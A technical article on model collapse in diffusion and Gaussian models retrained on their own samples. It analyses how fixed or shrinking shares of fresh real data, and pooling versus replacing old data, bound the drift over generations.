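# Retraining diffusion models on their own samples with a fixed share of fresh data: what bounds model collapse over generations

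## The retraining loop, diffusion models and the measures of drift

A diffusion model generates data, most often images, by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. Developers train these models on large datasets, many of which come from the open web, which now contains pictures made by earlier models as well as photographs. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) found the output of several older generators in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. A model trained on such a dataset learns partly from the output of earlier models, and its own pictures may end up in the training data of later ones. Over many rounds, this can make the generated data drift away from the real data, a process called *model collapse*. How far it drifts depends on how much new real data enters in each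 round and on the errors that each new model adds.

### One round of the loop

Let p_data stand for the distribution of the real data and p̂ⁱ for the distribution that the current model, in generation i, produces. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, set up the loop as follows. The developer assembles a training set in which a share α consists of fresh samples from p_data and the remaining 1 − α of samples from the current model. Nobody labels which is which. The training set then has the distribution

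qᵢ = α p_data + (1 − α) p̂ⁱ.

The developer trains a new model on this mixture, samples from the model to get p̂ⁱ⁺¹, mixes the samples with new real data, and repeats the process. With α = 0.1 and training sets of 10,000 images, each round uses 1,000 new real images and 9,000 generated ones.

The developer wants a model of p_data, but the training target is the mixture qᵢ. Without labels, the training procedure doesn't distinguish photographs from generated pictures, so even a perfect learner would reproduce the mixture. Suppose that 1% of real photographs show some rare subject and that the current model has stopped producing it. At α = 0.1, a training set of 10,000 pictures for the next model would contain about 10 of the subject, compared with 100 if every picture were real. A model that learned this set perfectly would show the subject 0.1% of the time, and more computing power wouldn't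 help, because the model would already match its training data.

If every later model is also perfect, the subject's frequency slowly climbs to 0.19%, then 0.27%, and about 0.65% after ten rounds. The mixture is a biased target, but the fresh share keeps pulling it back towards the real data, so a loop of perfect learners would eventually return to p_data. Drift lasts only if every round adds new errors. At α = 0, there is no fresh data to pull the mixture back, and the rare subject never returns.

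### Four data policies

The mixture above is one of several ways to combine old and new data, and results for one policy often fail for another.

In a pure self-consuming loop, α is 0 and each model trains only on samples from the one before. Alemohammad and colleagues call this the fully synthetic loop and treat it as a worst case. Few developers would run it on purpose, but it is the easiest policy to analyse. The first proofs of collapse are for a Gaussian refitted only to its own samples.

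A developer with a limited stock of real data may instead reuse the same real images in every round, which in the example means the same 1,000 photographs. These reduce drift to some degree, but they also preserve the chance features of one finite sample, so a subject that happens to be missing from the 1,000 stays missing. Fresh data in every round removes this limit, since ten rounds bring in 10,000 different photographs. Both policies yield training sets that are "10% real", so that figure alone doesn't show which one was used. Alemohammad and colleagues found that fixed real data only delayed degradation, while enough fresh data could prevent it.

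Under pooling, the developer keeps all data from earlier rounds. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared this with replacing, in which each round's synthetic data replace all earlier data. Its pool receives real data only at the start. If every round adds a synthetic batch as large as the original dataset, the real share falls to a half after one addition and a tenth after nine. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) studies a pool that also receives unlabelled fresh data in every round. Old synthetic samples stay in such a pool and slow recovery. Assuming perfect learning, *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) finds that convergence is polynomial with a pool but geometric when fresh data are mixed only with the latest model's samples.

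Terminology varies widely between papers. *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Self-Consuming Generative Models* (2024) uses the term "data cycles" and allows a separate weight for every past model. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) distinguishes full synthetic, balanced, incremental and expanding cycles. The meaning of α also varies. Turgeman and Tirer use it for the synthetic share, so their α = 0.9 corresponds to a fresh share of 0.1.

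### How a diffusion model works

A diffusion model relies on two processes, one that ruins data in a known way and one that undoes the damage. For the forward process, Khelifa and colleagues use the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, a random walk with a steady pull towards zero:

dX = −½ X dt + dB,

where B is Brownian motion, a continuous random jitter. After time t, an image X₀ has become

X_t = e^(−t/2) X₀ + √(1 − e^(−t)) Z,

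where Z is standard Gaussian noise, with one independent number for every pixel value. At t = 0.01 the image keeps 99.5% of its strength and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.1. At t = 1 the figures are 61% and 0.8. By t = 10 less than 1% of the image is left, and the rest is noise.

Running the process backwards requires the *score*, ∇ log q_t(x), which is the gradient of the log density of the noised data. At any noisy image, the score points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. For a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the score at x is −x, so at x = 2 it is −2 and points back towards the mean.

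The score for photographs has no known formula, but a neural network can estimate it. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains the standard method. The developer adds a known amount of noise to a training image and trains the network to predict that noise from the noisy image by minimizing the squared error. The best possible prediction is the average noise given the noisy image. The score equals minus this average divided by the noise's standard deviation, so a network that learns to predict the noise also learns to estimate the score.

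The training images come from the mixture, and so the network learns the mixture's score. This is a weighted average of the real and the synthetic one:

∇ log q_t = w ∇ log p_data,t + (1 − w) ∇ log p̂_t, with w = α p_data,t / q_t.

The weight w varies from place to place. It equals α where the real and generated densities are equal, and is close to 1 where the model generates almost nothing. In those regions the target is nearly the true score, but the network has few examples to learn it from because only the fresh share supplies any.

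To sample, the developer draws pure noise at a large time T and steps backwards. A step of size h replaces the current image y by

y + h(½ y + s(y, t)) + √h z,

where s is the learned score and z is new Gaussian noise. With an exact score, the right starting distribution and infinitely small steps, this reverse process passes through the same distributions as the forward one, in the opposite order, and arrives at the training distribution.

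In practice, developers stop the reverse process at a small positive time t₀ because the score becomes unmanageably large near zero. For a dataset consisting of a single image, the noised distribution is a narrow bell curve with variance 1 − e^(−t). The score's typical size is then about 10 per pixel value at t = 0.01 and about 100 at t = 0.0001, and it grows without limit as t goes to 0. Real image collections are less extreme, but they too fill only a thin part of the space of possible pixel values. *Minimax Optimality of Score-based Diffusion Models* (2024) bounds the accumulated score error by a quantity proportional to t₀^(−d/2)/n, for n training samples in d dimensions. In ten dimensions, halving t₀ multiplies this bound by 32.

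With early stopping, the sampler's target is the training distribution with a little noise left in it. At t₀ = 0.01, that noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in every pixel value. Some modern samplers apply a final correction, but stopping above zero is still standard, according to *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026). The paper shows that this leftover noise alone, repeated every round, produces drift.

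### Where errors enter

Early stopping is one of four sources of error that Khelifa and colleagues list in that paper. Another is score estimation. The network's score differs from the mixture's because the network has limited capacity and a finite training set. Discretisation error arises because a computer takes finite steps where the theory assumes a continuous process. Finally, initialisation error arises because the sampler starts from pure noise, while the forward process leaves a trace of the data at time T that fades exponentially as T grows.

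The four interact. A larger T reduces the initialisation error but lengthens the path over which score errors accumulate. In a standard bound quoted in *Error accumulation in reverse diffusion with an imperfect score* (2026), the score term grows like √T. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that score errors matter more at times when the sampler takes larger steps.

The stopping time t₀ involves a harsher trade-off. *Convergence of Deterministic and Stochastic Diffusion-Model Samplers* (2025) gives a single bound with a separate term for each source of error. Its early-stopping term is √(d t₀), which is about 5.5, or 0.1 per pixel value, for 32 by 32 colour images (d = 3,072) and t₀ = 0.01. The other three terms all contain the factor exp(R²/2t₀), where R bounds the size of the data, and this factor grows very quickly as t₀ shrinks. This is a worst-case bound, and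 actual samplers may do far better, but it explains why setting t₀ almost to zero can reduce the early-stopping error while increasing the others.

Discretisation and initialisation errors are easier to reduce than score error, because more computing power allows smaller steps and a longer horizon T. Score error depends on the training data, which the loop partly supplies. In *Quantifying Error Propagation*, Khelifa and colleagues therefore track only the score error.

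### Measuring the drift

Two of the usual measures compare densities point by point. For a generated distribution p and a reference distribution r, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(p/r) over samples from p. The chi-squared divergence, χ²(p‖r), is the average of (p/r − 1)² over samples from r. Both are zero when the distributions are identical.

The Wasserstein-2 distance measures how far probability mass must move to turn p into r. It is the square root of the smallest average squared distance between paired samples, one from each distribution, over all ways of pairing them. It stays finite even when the two distributions don't overlap. For example, the distance between a point mass at 0 and a point mass at 3 is 3, while KL and chi-squared are both infinite. This makes it the natural measure for early stopping, which involves comparing smooth, slightly noisy samples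 with raw data that may have no density.

If the real data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, four faulty generators would score as follows.

| Generated bell curve | KL | Chi-squared | Wasserstein-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean moved to 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.1 |
| Mean moved to 3 | 4.5 | about 8,100 | 3 |
| Standard deviation reduced to 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation raised to 1.5 | 0.22 | infinite | 0.5 |

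For the small shift, chi-squared is about twice KL, as it is for small errors in general. For large errors, the measures differ. Wasserstein-2 gives the too-narrow and the too-wide generator the same distance, whereas chi-squared is modest for the narrow one and infinite for the wide one, because the wide one puts too much mass where real data are extremely rare. Omissions add little to chi-squared. A generator that drops the rarest 1% of the data and is otherwise perfect has a chi-squared divergence of only 0.01.

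Khelifa and colleagues track two chi-squared divergences through the retraining loop. The accumulated divergence, Dᵢ = χ²(p̂ⁱ‖p_data), compares the current model with the real data. The one-round divergence, Iᵢ = χ²(p̂ⁱ⁺¹‖qᵢ), compares a new model with the mixture it trained on. Chi-squared makes the effect of mixing easy to compute, because the mixture's divergence from the real data is exactly (1 − α)² Dᵢ. A fresh share of α = 0.1 removes 19% of the accumulated divergence before training begins, and a share of 0.5 removes 75%.

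None of these quantities is practical to compute for photographs, so experimenters mostly report the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced. They passed real and generated images through Inception, an image-recognition network, and recorded the activations of a late layer. They then fitted one Gaussian to the real activations, with mean m_w and covariance C_w, and another to the activations of 50,000 generated images, with mean m and covariance C. FID is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the two Gaussians:

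FID = ‖m − m_w‖² + Tr(C + C_w − 2(C C_w)^(1/2)).

Lower is better. For a sense of scale, the paper shows generated faces at scores from 500 down to 3.

FID compares only means and covariances. In one dimension, a generator that outputs −1 or +1 with equal chance has the same mean and variance as a standard normal distribution, so the formula gives zero, although the Wasserstein-2 distance between them is about 0.64. FID scores are also hard to compare across papers that use different features. Alemohammad and colleagues, for instance, replaced Inception with a digit-recognition network for their handwritten digits.

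### What counts as collapse

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions of model collapse. Some authors use the term for error that grows without limit, others for any increase in error. Some mean that the tails of the distribution disappear, that separate modes (clusters of similar data) vanish or merge, or that the variance falls to zero. Others mean that the models begin to produce things no real dataset contains.

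A single paper can use more than one measure of drift. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who introduced the term "model collapse", described early collapse as a loss of the distribution's tails and late collapse as a blurring of its modes. But one of their main theorems, on a Gaussian repeatedly refitted to its own samples, shows that the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this growth to drift in the fitted mean.

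Researchers have read the same curve in opposite ways. Alemohammad and colleagues repeatedly trained a face generator on a fixed real dataset plus a growing pool of synthetic faces. FID doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They saw this as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw it as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because they use the word to mean an error that keeps growing. Schaeffer co-wrote both that paper and the later survey of definitions, so he isn't neutral, but this explanation of the disagreement looks right. The formal definition in Alemohammad and colleagues' paper, an expected distance that "grows with t", doesn't quite settle which reading is correct, because a curve can grow for five rounds and then stop.

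Quality and diversity can also move in opposite directions. Alemohammad and colleagues measured *precision* (how realistic the samples are) and *recall* (how much of the real variety they cover). When they biased the sampler towards typical images, precision rose, but recall fell faster than it did without the bias. A faint cross-hatched pattern in their generated faces grew stronger with each generation of a pure loop without that bias. A test for missing tails could overlook this added artefact.

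Measures of drift also differ in whether they average over runs or describe a single run. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) defines collapse by the probability that one run ends up far from the truth, on the grounds that nobody trains a large model many times to take the average.

Whether a loop with a fixed fresh share has collapsed can depend on the definition of collapse. Khelifa and colleagues prove that, with t₀ held constant and every other error removed, such a loop settles at a finite distance from the real data. They call the distribution it settles at the "collapse distribution", but by the standard of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, the same loop has avoided collapse.

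## A Gaussian refitted to its own samples, with and without fresh data

The simplest model to put through the retraining loop is a normal distribution. Suppose the real data are single numbers from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Training the model means computing the mean and variance of n numbers, and sampling from it means drawing n new numbers from a normal distribution with that mean and variance. The only source of error is chance, since n numbers almost never have exactly the mean and variance of the distribution they came from. Unlike a diffusion model, this model has no score to learn and no sampler to stop early.

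### The pure loop

Let α = 0, and write μᵢ and σᵢ² for the fitted mean and variance after i rounds, with the true values at i = 0. One more round gives

μᵢ₊₁ = μᵢ + (σᵢ/√n) Z,

σᵢ₊₁² = σᵢ² S,

where Z is a standard normal number and S is the average of n − 1 squared standard normal numbers, both drawn anew in each round. The mean takes a random step whose size depends on the current spread, and a random factor multiplies the variance. That factor averages exactly 1, because the fit divides by n − 1 instead of n, the usual correction for bias.

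Suppose many developers run this loop independently and someone pools the numbers their models generate in round i. Each round adds σ²/n to the variance of the fitted mean, while the fitted variance still averages σ². The pooled numbers therefore have variance σ²(1 + i/n), which doubles by round 100 if n = 100. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) gives this formula as an approximation for large samples, but it is exact when the variance is fitted with the n − 1 divisor.

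In a single loop, however, the fitted variance tends to zero. After i rounds it is σ² times a product of i random factors, which tends to shrink even though each factor averages 1. Suppose each factor were 1.5 or 0.5 with equal chance. One rise and one fall would multiply the variance by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so a run with equally many of each would lose a quarter of its variance every two rounds on average. The average over all runs stays constant only because the variance grows very large in a few of them. In the Gaussian loop the factors are much closer to 1, and the logarithm of the variance falls by about 1/n per round. A typical run has 37% of its original variance left after n rounds and less than 1% after 5n.

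As the spread shrinks, the mean moves in smaller steps and eventually settles at some value. For large n, half of all runs end with a mean within about 0.8σ of the true mean. The squared error of the mean, averaged over all runs, still grows by σ²/n every round, again because of the rare runs whose variance explodes.

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* shows both effects in a simulation of 10,000 runs with n = 100, σ = 1 and a known mean. The fitted variance was below 0.05 in about 10% of the runs after 100 rounds and in more than 70% after 500. Yet at round 500 the largest variance exceeded 10,000, and the average squared error of the variance exceeded 12,000. The run with the largest variance contributed at least 10,000 of that average. The exact expected squared error, (1 + 2/n)⁵⁰⁰ − 1, is about 20,000, so even 10,000 runs were too few to include the rarest, largest variances.

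Shumailov and colleagues prove that when a Gaussian is repeatedly refitted to a fixed number of its own samples, the expected squared Wasserstein-2 distance from the original distribution grows without limit, while the fitted variance goes to zero with probability 1. The original data needn't be Gaussian. The theorem covers only training sets that come entirely from the newest model. The article misprinted this condition, and *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) fixed it.

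Schaeffer and colleagues trace this growth to the mean, and the one-dimensional case shows why. The squared distance is (μᵢ − μ)² + (σᵢ − σ)². The expected value of the first term is iσ²/n, which has no upper limit, while that of the second never exceeds 2σ². The loss of diversity comes from the shrinking variance, which is the greater concern for anyone training one model at a time because it happens in nearly every run.

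### How long the pure loop takes to collapse

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2025), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, bound the probability that the fitted standard deviation is still above some threshold ε after k rounds:

P(σₖ > ε) ≤ (σ/ε) e^(−k/(4n−1)).

The expected standard deviation shrinks by a factor of about 1 − 1/(4n) per round, and a positive quantity with a small average is unlikely to be large. With n = 100 and σ = 1, the resulting bound guarantees that at least 95% of runs have a standard deviation below 0.1 after about 2,100 rounds. If we treat the logarithm of the variance as normally distributed, 95% of runs reach that level after closer to 1,300 rounds, and the median run does after about 450. Suresh and colleagues summarise their result as collapse at roughly n iterations, which is the right scaling, but a typical run still has 61% of its original standard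 deviation at round n.

In discrete data, such as the words in a corpus, a word that occurs λ times in the original data survives k rounds with probability at least 1 − e^(−λ/k). A subject with 100 pictures in a set of 10,000 would have at least a 63% chance of lasting 100 rounds if the model introduced no error beyond resampling subjects at their current frequencies.

A larger fixed sample size slows the collapse but never stops it. A developer with no fresh data would have to generate more samples each round, and the supplement to *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* shows that the number must grow faster than linearly to keep the expected error bounded. When σ is known, doubling an initial sample of n every round would keep the variance of the mean below 2σ²/n, but with n = 100 that requires about 100 million samples by round 20.

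### Adding a fixed fresh share

Now let αn of the n numbers in every round be new real ones, take the rest from the current model, and discard all earlier data. Write δᵢ = μᵢ − μ for the error of the mean. Apart from chance, the real numbers average to μ and the generated ones to μᵢ, so the combined average is off by only (1 − α)δᵢ:

δᵢ₊₁ = (1 − α)δᵢ + noise.

The noise is the usual sampling error of an average of n numbers and has variance σ²/n. It is independent of δᵢ apart from its size, so the variance Vᵢ of the error obeys

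Vᵢ₊₁ = (1 − α)² Vᵢ + σ²/n.

It stops changing when the amount that mixing removes equals the amount that sampling adds:

V = σ² / (n[1 − (1 − α)²]) = σ² / (nα(2 − α)).

He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, prove a more general formula with separate weights for real and generated data, which reduces to this one when all the numbers have equal weight. They fit the variances of the real and generated numbers separately and then average them. A developer without labels to distinguish real from generated numbers would compute a single variance for the whole batch, which also includes the effect of the gap between the two groups' means. For n = 100 and α = 0.1, using the single variance raises V from 0.053 to about 0.055.

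The table gives V for n = 100 and σ = 1. The last column shows how many real data points a plain average would need to be as accurate as the loop's limit.

| Fresh share α | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 20 | Limit | Equivalent real points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.200 | none | – |
| 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.046 | 0.140 | 0.253 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.053 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 75 |
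| 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 99 |

Without fresh data, the error grows by 0.01 per round. With 10% fresh data, it levels off at about the error that the loop without fresh data reaches after five rounds. Raising the fresh share from 10% to 50% lowers this limit by three quarters, but going from 50% to 90% lowers the remaining error by only a quarter. Smaller shares take longer to help, and at round 5 the loop with 2% fresh data is barely better than the one with none.

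Each round also pulls the fitted variance back towards σ², so it no longer drifts to zero, but it keeps fluctuating. With α = 0.1 and n = 100, the formula of He and colleagues gives it a mean squared error of about 0.12, so it is typically off by about a third. They also find that the expected squared error of the variance still goes to infinity if the weight on real data is below roughly one over the number of generated points. A loop that weights every number equally is above this threshold with as few as two real numbers per round.

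The error is therefore bounded at any fixed fresh share, but while n stays fixed it doesn't vanish, however long the loop runs. By round 20 the 10% loop has used at least 200 real samples, whose average would have a variance of 0.005, a tenth of the loop's. The loop does worse because a real batch influences later models only through the fitted mean, and that influence is multiplied by 1 − α each round. He and colleagues attribute this error floor to the policy of discarding old data, not to recursive training as such. Turgeman and Tirer prove that the floor disappears under pooling.

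Ten real numbers alone give a variance of 0.1. Adding 90 generated ones nearly halves that error, because they hold information from earlier real batches. If the developer knew which numbers were real, the best constant weight on them at α = 0.1 would be 28% instead of 10%, and V would fall from 0.053 to 0.028. At α = 0.5 the best weight is 61.8%, the reciprocal of the golden ratio, and the gain over equal weighting is small.

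The factor (1 − α)² also appears beyond the Gaussian case. *Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Venkataramanan, 2026) starts with the same Gaussian loop and finds the same discount for the score errors of past generations.

### Borkar's general version

Borkar (2025) proves in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* that the contrast between α = 0 and α > 0 doesn't depend on the data being Gaussian. His data can be numbers, images or paths of a diffusion process. Each of the n points in a new round is a fresh real one with probability α and otherwise comes from the model. He assumes that the model fits its training data exactly, so sampling from it amounts to redrawing from the previous round's points.

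If 30% of the current images in the pure loop show a cat, the share in the next round will probably be a little higher or lower, but on average it will be 30%. A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is called a *martingale*, and by a standard theorem a martingale that stays between fixed limits converges with probability 1. Redrawing keeps changing the share of cats until it reaches 0 or 1, so it can settle only at one of those values. The same is true of every other feature of the images, so the loop ends with n copies of a single image. That image is random, with a 30% chance of showing a cat.

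With α > 0, fresh images keep pulling the expected share of cats back towards the real share, and they prevent a set of identical images from lasting. The model's distribution keeps fluctuating, but its long-run average is the real distribution. The samples are noisier than independent real data, and Borkar calls this state "degeneration" to distinguish it from collapse.

Borkar stresses that this holds for any outside source, "howsoever minor". This is correct in the infinite long run, but it offers little reassurance when the source is minor. A correct average also does not rule out collapse, because the pure loop has one too. Each run of that loop ends with a single image, and over many runs those images follow the real distribution. It is more useful to measure how varied the set is within one run. In Borkar's loop with n = 100, one can calculate the long-run probability that two images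 picked from the current set are copies of the same real image. It is about 4% with ten fresh images per round on average, and about 83% with one fresh image every ten rounds. In the second case, the loop spends most of its time close to collapse, though it never stays there. Borkar leaves the speed of convergence and the effect of imperfect fits to future research.

### From a Gaussian to a neural network

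The Gaussian loop shows that sampling error alone can destroy a model's diversity and that a fixed share of fresh data is enough to bound the damage. Some evidence suggests that this carries over to neural networks. Turgeman and Tirer report that the FID of a diffusion model retrained on the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10 correlates with their Gaussian theory across several real-data ratios. Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model on generated text and found only minor degradation when each round included a random 10% of the original data, but clear degradation when it included none. The comparison isn't clean because the models with original data also trained for ten passes instead of five. The 10% was also old data rather than fresh.

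The Gaussian is a poor guide to the speed of collapse. A Gaussian refitted to 10,000 of its own samples each round would lose about 0.05% of its variance in five rounds. In the face-generation experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, FID doubled in five rounds, although the real data stayed in the training set throughout. Sampling error in two well-estimated parameters can't account for that. Shumailov and colleagues list two further sources of error, neither of which affects a Gaussian fitted to Gaussian data: a model family may be unable to represent the data, and a training procedure may fail to find the best model in the family.

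For a Gaussian with the same variance in each of d dimensions, the squared error of the mean is d times the one-dimensional value. The bound on score error in diffusion models, however, contains the factor t₀^(−d/2), which grows exponentially with d when t₀ is below 1.

How the loop collapses also depends on the model. Suresh and colleagues analyse a mixture of two equally weighted Gaussians centred at −μ and +μ. In the pure loop, the variance of both goes to zero but μ settles at a constant, so the loop can end with two points, whereas Borkar's ends with one. Neither Gaussian can disappear, because the fitting rule always gives each half the weight. Neural networks are fitted differently, and the effects of that can't be worked out from a Gaussian. *A dynamical systems view of training generative models and the memorization phenomenon* (Athreya, Bhattacharya and Borkar, 2026) applies the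 martingale argument to a diffusion model that keeps training while it generates. In the paper's analysis, which relies on a stylised loss function, the model repeats nearly the same image until slow changes in its parameters shift it to a different one.

The Gaussian model's most important omission is probably bias. Its fit is as likely to put the mean too high as too low, so the errors partly cancel. If every fit also shifted the mean by a small amount b in the same direction, the total shift after i rounds of the pure loop would be ib. With a fresh share α, the total shift would settle at b/α, the solution of δ = (1 − α)δ + b. At α = 0.1 the loop multiplies the bias by ten, but the standard deviation of the random error by only 2.3. A larger n reduces the random error, but it reduces the bias only if b shrinks as n grows.

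## Keeping old data and letting the fresh share shrink: exact Gaussian results

A loop that discards old data ends at an error floor because each real batch loses influence in every later round. Pooling keeps every batch in the training set. Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared the two policies because most earlier studies had assumed that new data replaces old, whereas training sets collected from the web tend to grow. For example, the first three generations of Meta's Llama language models trained on 1.4, 2 and 15 trillion tokens (word fragments).

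They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data were synthetic. Each model generated a new collection of the same size for the next round. The error on held-out text rose from round to round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the two were pooled. Pooling also gives later models more text, so the researchers ran a third version in which the training set grew just as fast but contained only generated stories. The error still rose, though more slowly. Pooling worked less well for an image model trained on faces, where the error rose slowly and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

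Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues had already shown that, for linear regression, the test error grows linearly under replacing. Gerstgrasser and colleagues extended that analysis to prove that the error stays bounded under pooling. We can see why by fitting the mean of a Gaussian. Suppose the pool starts with n real samples and every later round adds n generated ones. In round s the new batch makes up 1/s of the pool, so its sampling error adds only σ²/(ns²) to the variance of the fitted mean. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so the variance never exceeds about 1.64σ²/n. Under replacing, every round adds the full σ²/n. In the third version, where the training set grows but is fully synthetic, round s adds σ²/(ns). The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … diverges, so the variance grows without limit, but only logarithmically.

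Pooling therefore stops the drift even without fresh data, but improving on the first n real data points requires new real data.

### A criterion for pools that receive fresh data

Turgeman and Tirer start with a pool of n_r real points from a Gaussian. In round t, a batch of n_b(t) points joins the pool. Each new point is real with probability α_t and otherwise comes from the current model. The developer has no labels and refits the mean and covariance to the whole pool, which then holds N_{t+1} points. The batch's weight in the pool is w_t = n_b(t)/N_{t+1}. The fitted Gaussian converges to the real one if and only if

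Σ α_t w_t = ∞.

The mean, the covariance and the expected squared Wasserstein-2 distance either all converge or all fail to.

In one dimension the argument is short. Generated numbers repeat the current error δ_t of the mean, on average, and real ones have none, so

δ_{t+1} = (1 − α_t w_t) δ_t + noise.

Setting w_t = 1 gives the equation for the loop that discards old data. Over many rounds, the error of the original sample is multiplied by the product of the factors 1 − α_t w_t. This product tends to zero exactly when the sum of the α_t w_t is infinite. If the sum is finite, a fixed fraction of the original sample's error remains permanently, which is why the condition is necessary.

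It is also sufficient, because a pool limits the total noise. Round t adds at most σ²n_b(t)/N_{t+1}² to the variance, which is at most σ²(1/N_t − 1/N_{t+1}). Neighbouring terms cancel when these differences are summed over all rounds, so the total is at most σ²/n_r. So for any ε > 0, the noise added after some round totals less than ε. The error from before that round shrinks to zero with the product. This step fails under replacing, because every round adds σ²/n and the total is infinite.

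On average, the fitted variance is too small by exactly V_t, the variance of the fitted mean. This bias doesn't compound over rounds, because the fitted mean also misses the true mean by an average squared distance of V_t. The two effects cancel, so a generated number's expected squared distance from the true mean is exactly σ², the same as a real number's. The fit underestimates the variance only because it measures spread around the pool's own mean. Turgeman and Tirer also show that V_t never exceeds 2σ²/n_r, so a pool that starts with 100 real numbers keeps at least 98% of the variance on average, even with no fresh data. By comparison, a typical pure loop that replaces its 100 numbers each round has lost 63% of the variance by round 100.

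### Which schedules pass

With batches of constant size, the weight of a new batch falls like 1/t, so the criterion depends on whether the sum of α_t/t is infinite. The table applies this criterion to several schedules. Its last column gives the approximate number of real points added by round 100,000 if each batch has ten points.

| Fresh share in round t | Converges to the real distribution? | Real points added |
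|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | yes | 100,000 |
| 1/ln(t + 2) | yes | 96,000 |
| 1/(ln(t + 2))² | no | 9,500 |
| 1/√t | no | 6,300 |
| 1/t | no | 120 |

Every schedule that fails here still supplies an unlimited amount of real data in the long run, but the data arrive when the pool is already so large that they barely change the fit. Turgeman and Tirer simulated the 1/√t schedule for 100,000 rounds, starting from 20 real points, and the error approached a positive limit. According to their recursion, that limit is about the error of a fit to 100 real points, although the pool had received more than 6,000.

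A schedule can pass the test and still reduce the error too slowly to be useful in practice. Under the 1/ln t schedule, the squared error falls only like 1/(ln t)², so going from round 1,000 to round 1,000,000 divides it by four.

Any fixed share above zero passes, whatever the batch sizes. A shrinking share passes more easily if the batches grow. If each batch doubles the pool, its weight is always a half, and even a share of 1/t passes. With this doubling, a fixed 10% share would halve the squared error in about seven rounds, but the pool would by then be more than 100 times as large.

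### How fast the error falls

For a fixed share and constant batches of n, the variance of the fitted mean follows

V_{t+1} ≈ (1 − 2α/t) V_t + σ²/(nt²).

The first term shrinks old errors like t^(−2α). Noise that enters in round s has therefore shrunk by a factor of (s/t)^(2α) by round t, and adding up all rounds gives

V_t ≈ t^(−2α) [constant + (σ²/n) Σ s^(2α−2)].

If α is above 1/2, the sum grows like t^(2α−1) and V_t falls like 1/t, the usual rate for an average of real data. If α is below 1/2, the sum converges and V_t falls like t^(−2α). The exponent is therefore min(1, 2α). This agrees with the rates that Turgeman and Tirer prove, except at α = 1/2, where the error falls like (ln t)/t. Their proof covers the mean, and in their simulations the covariance behaved the same way.

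When most of each batch is real, the squared error is eventually only a constant factor larger than that of an all-real pool of the same size. At α = 0.75, that factor is 2. When less than half of each batch is real, the factor keeps growing over the rounds. At α = 0.1, the squared error falls like t^(−0.2), so halving it takes 2⁵ = 32 times as many rounds. At α = 0.01, halving it takes about 10¹⁵ times as many.

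The next table gives V for σ = 1 when the pool starts with 100 real numbers and gains 100 numbers per round. The last column repeats the limits for a loop that discards old data.

| Fresh share α | Round 5 | Round 20 | Round 100 | Round 1,000 | Limit under replacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0146 | 0.0159 | 0.0163 | 0.0164 | none |
| 0.1 | 0.0118 | 0.0102 | 0.0077 | 0.0049 | 0.053 |
| 0.5 | 0.0051 | 0.0020 | 0.0006 | 0.00008 | 0.013 |
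| 1 | 0.0020 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.010 |

Pooling is much better than replacing at every share. But with 10% fresh data, the error rises at first and peaks in round 4. It returns to its starting value around round 23 and falls to half of it only around round 940. By then the pool contains about 9,500 real data points, and averaging only those would give a squared error nearly 50 times smaller than that of the pooled estimate. In Turgeman and Tirer's simulation, which had smaller batches, the error at α = 0.1 rose by 25% before it began to fall.

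The generated numbers in a pool carry no information that the real ones lack, so a developer who could identify them should remove them. As the pool grows, the benefit of removing them stays bounded if most new data are real but grows without limit if most are generated. For fresh shares of 5% to 10% and a pool of a million points, Turgeman and Tirer calculate that perfect detection would increase the effective sample size about a thousandfold.

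The slow rate comes from plain averaging, so labels aren't the only remedy. Suppose the developer knows α and the mean m of the model that generated part of a batch. The batch average x̄ has expected value αμ + (1 − α)m, so (x̄ − (1 − α)m)/α is an unbiased estimate of μ. The average of t such estimates has a squared error of about σ²/(α²nt), which falls like 1/t at any fixed share. With α = 0.1 and n = 100, this method becomes more accurate than plain averaging after about 135 rounds, and by round 1,000 its squared error is 0.001, compared with 0.005 for plain averaging. Subtracting a model's contribution from a mixture of photographs would be far harder than subtracting a mean.

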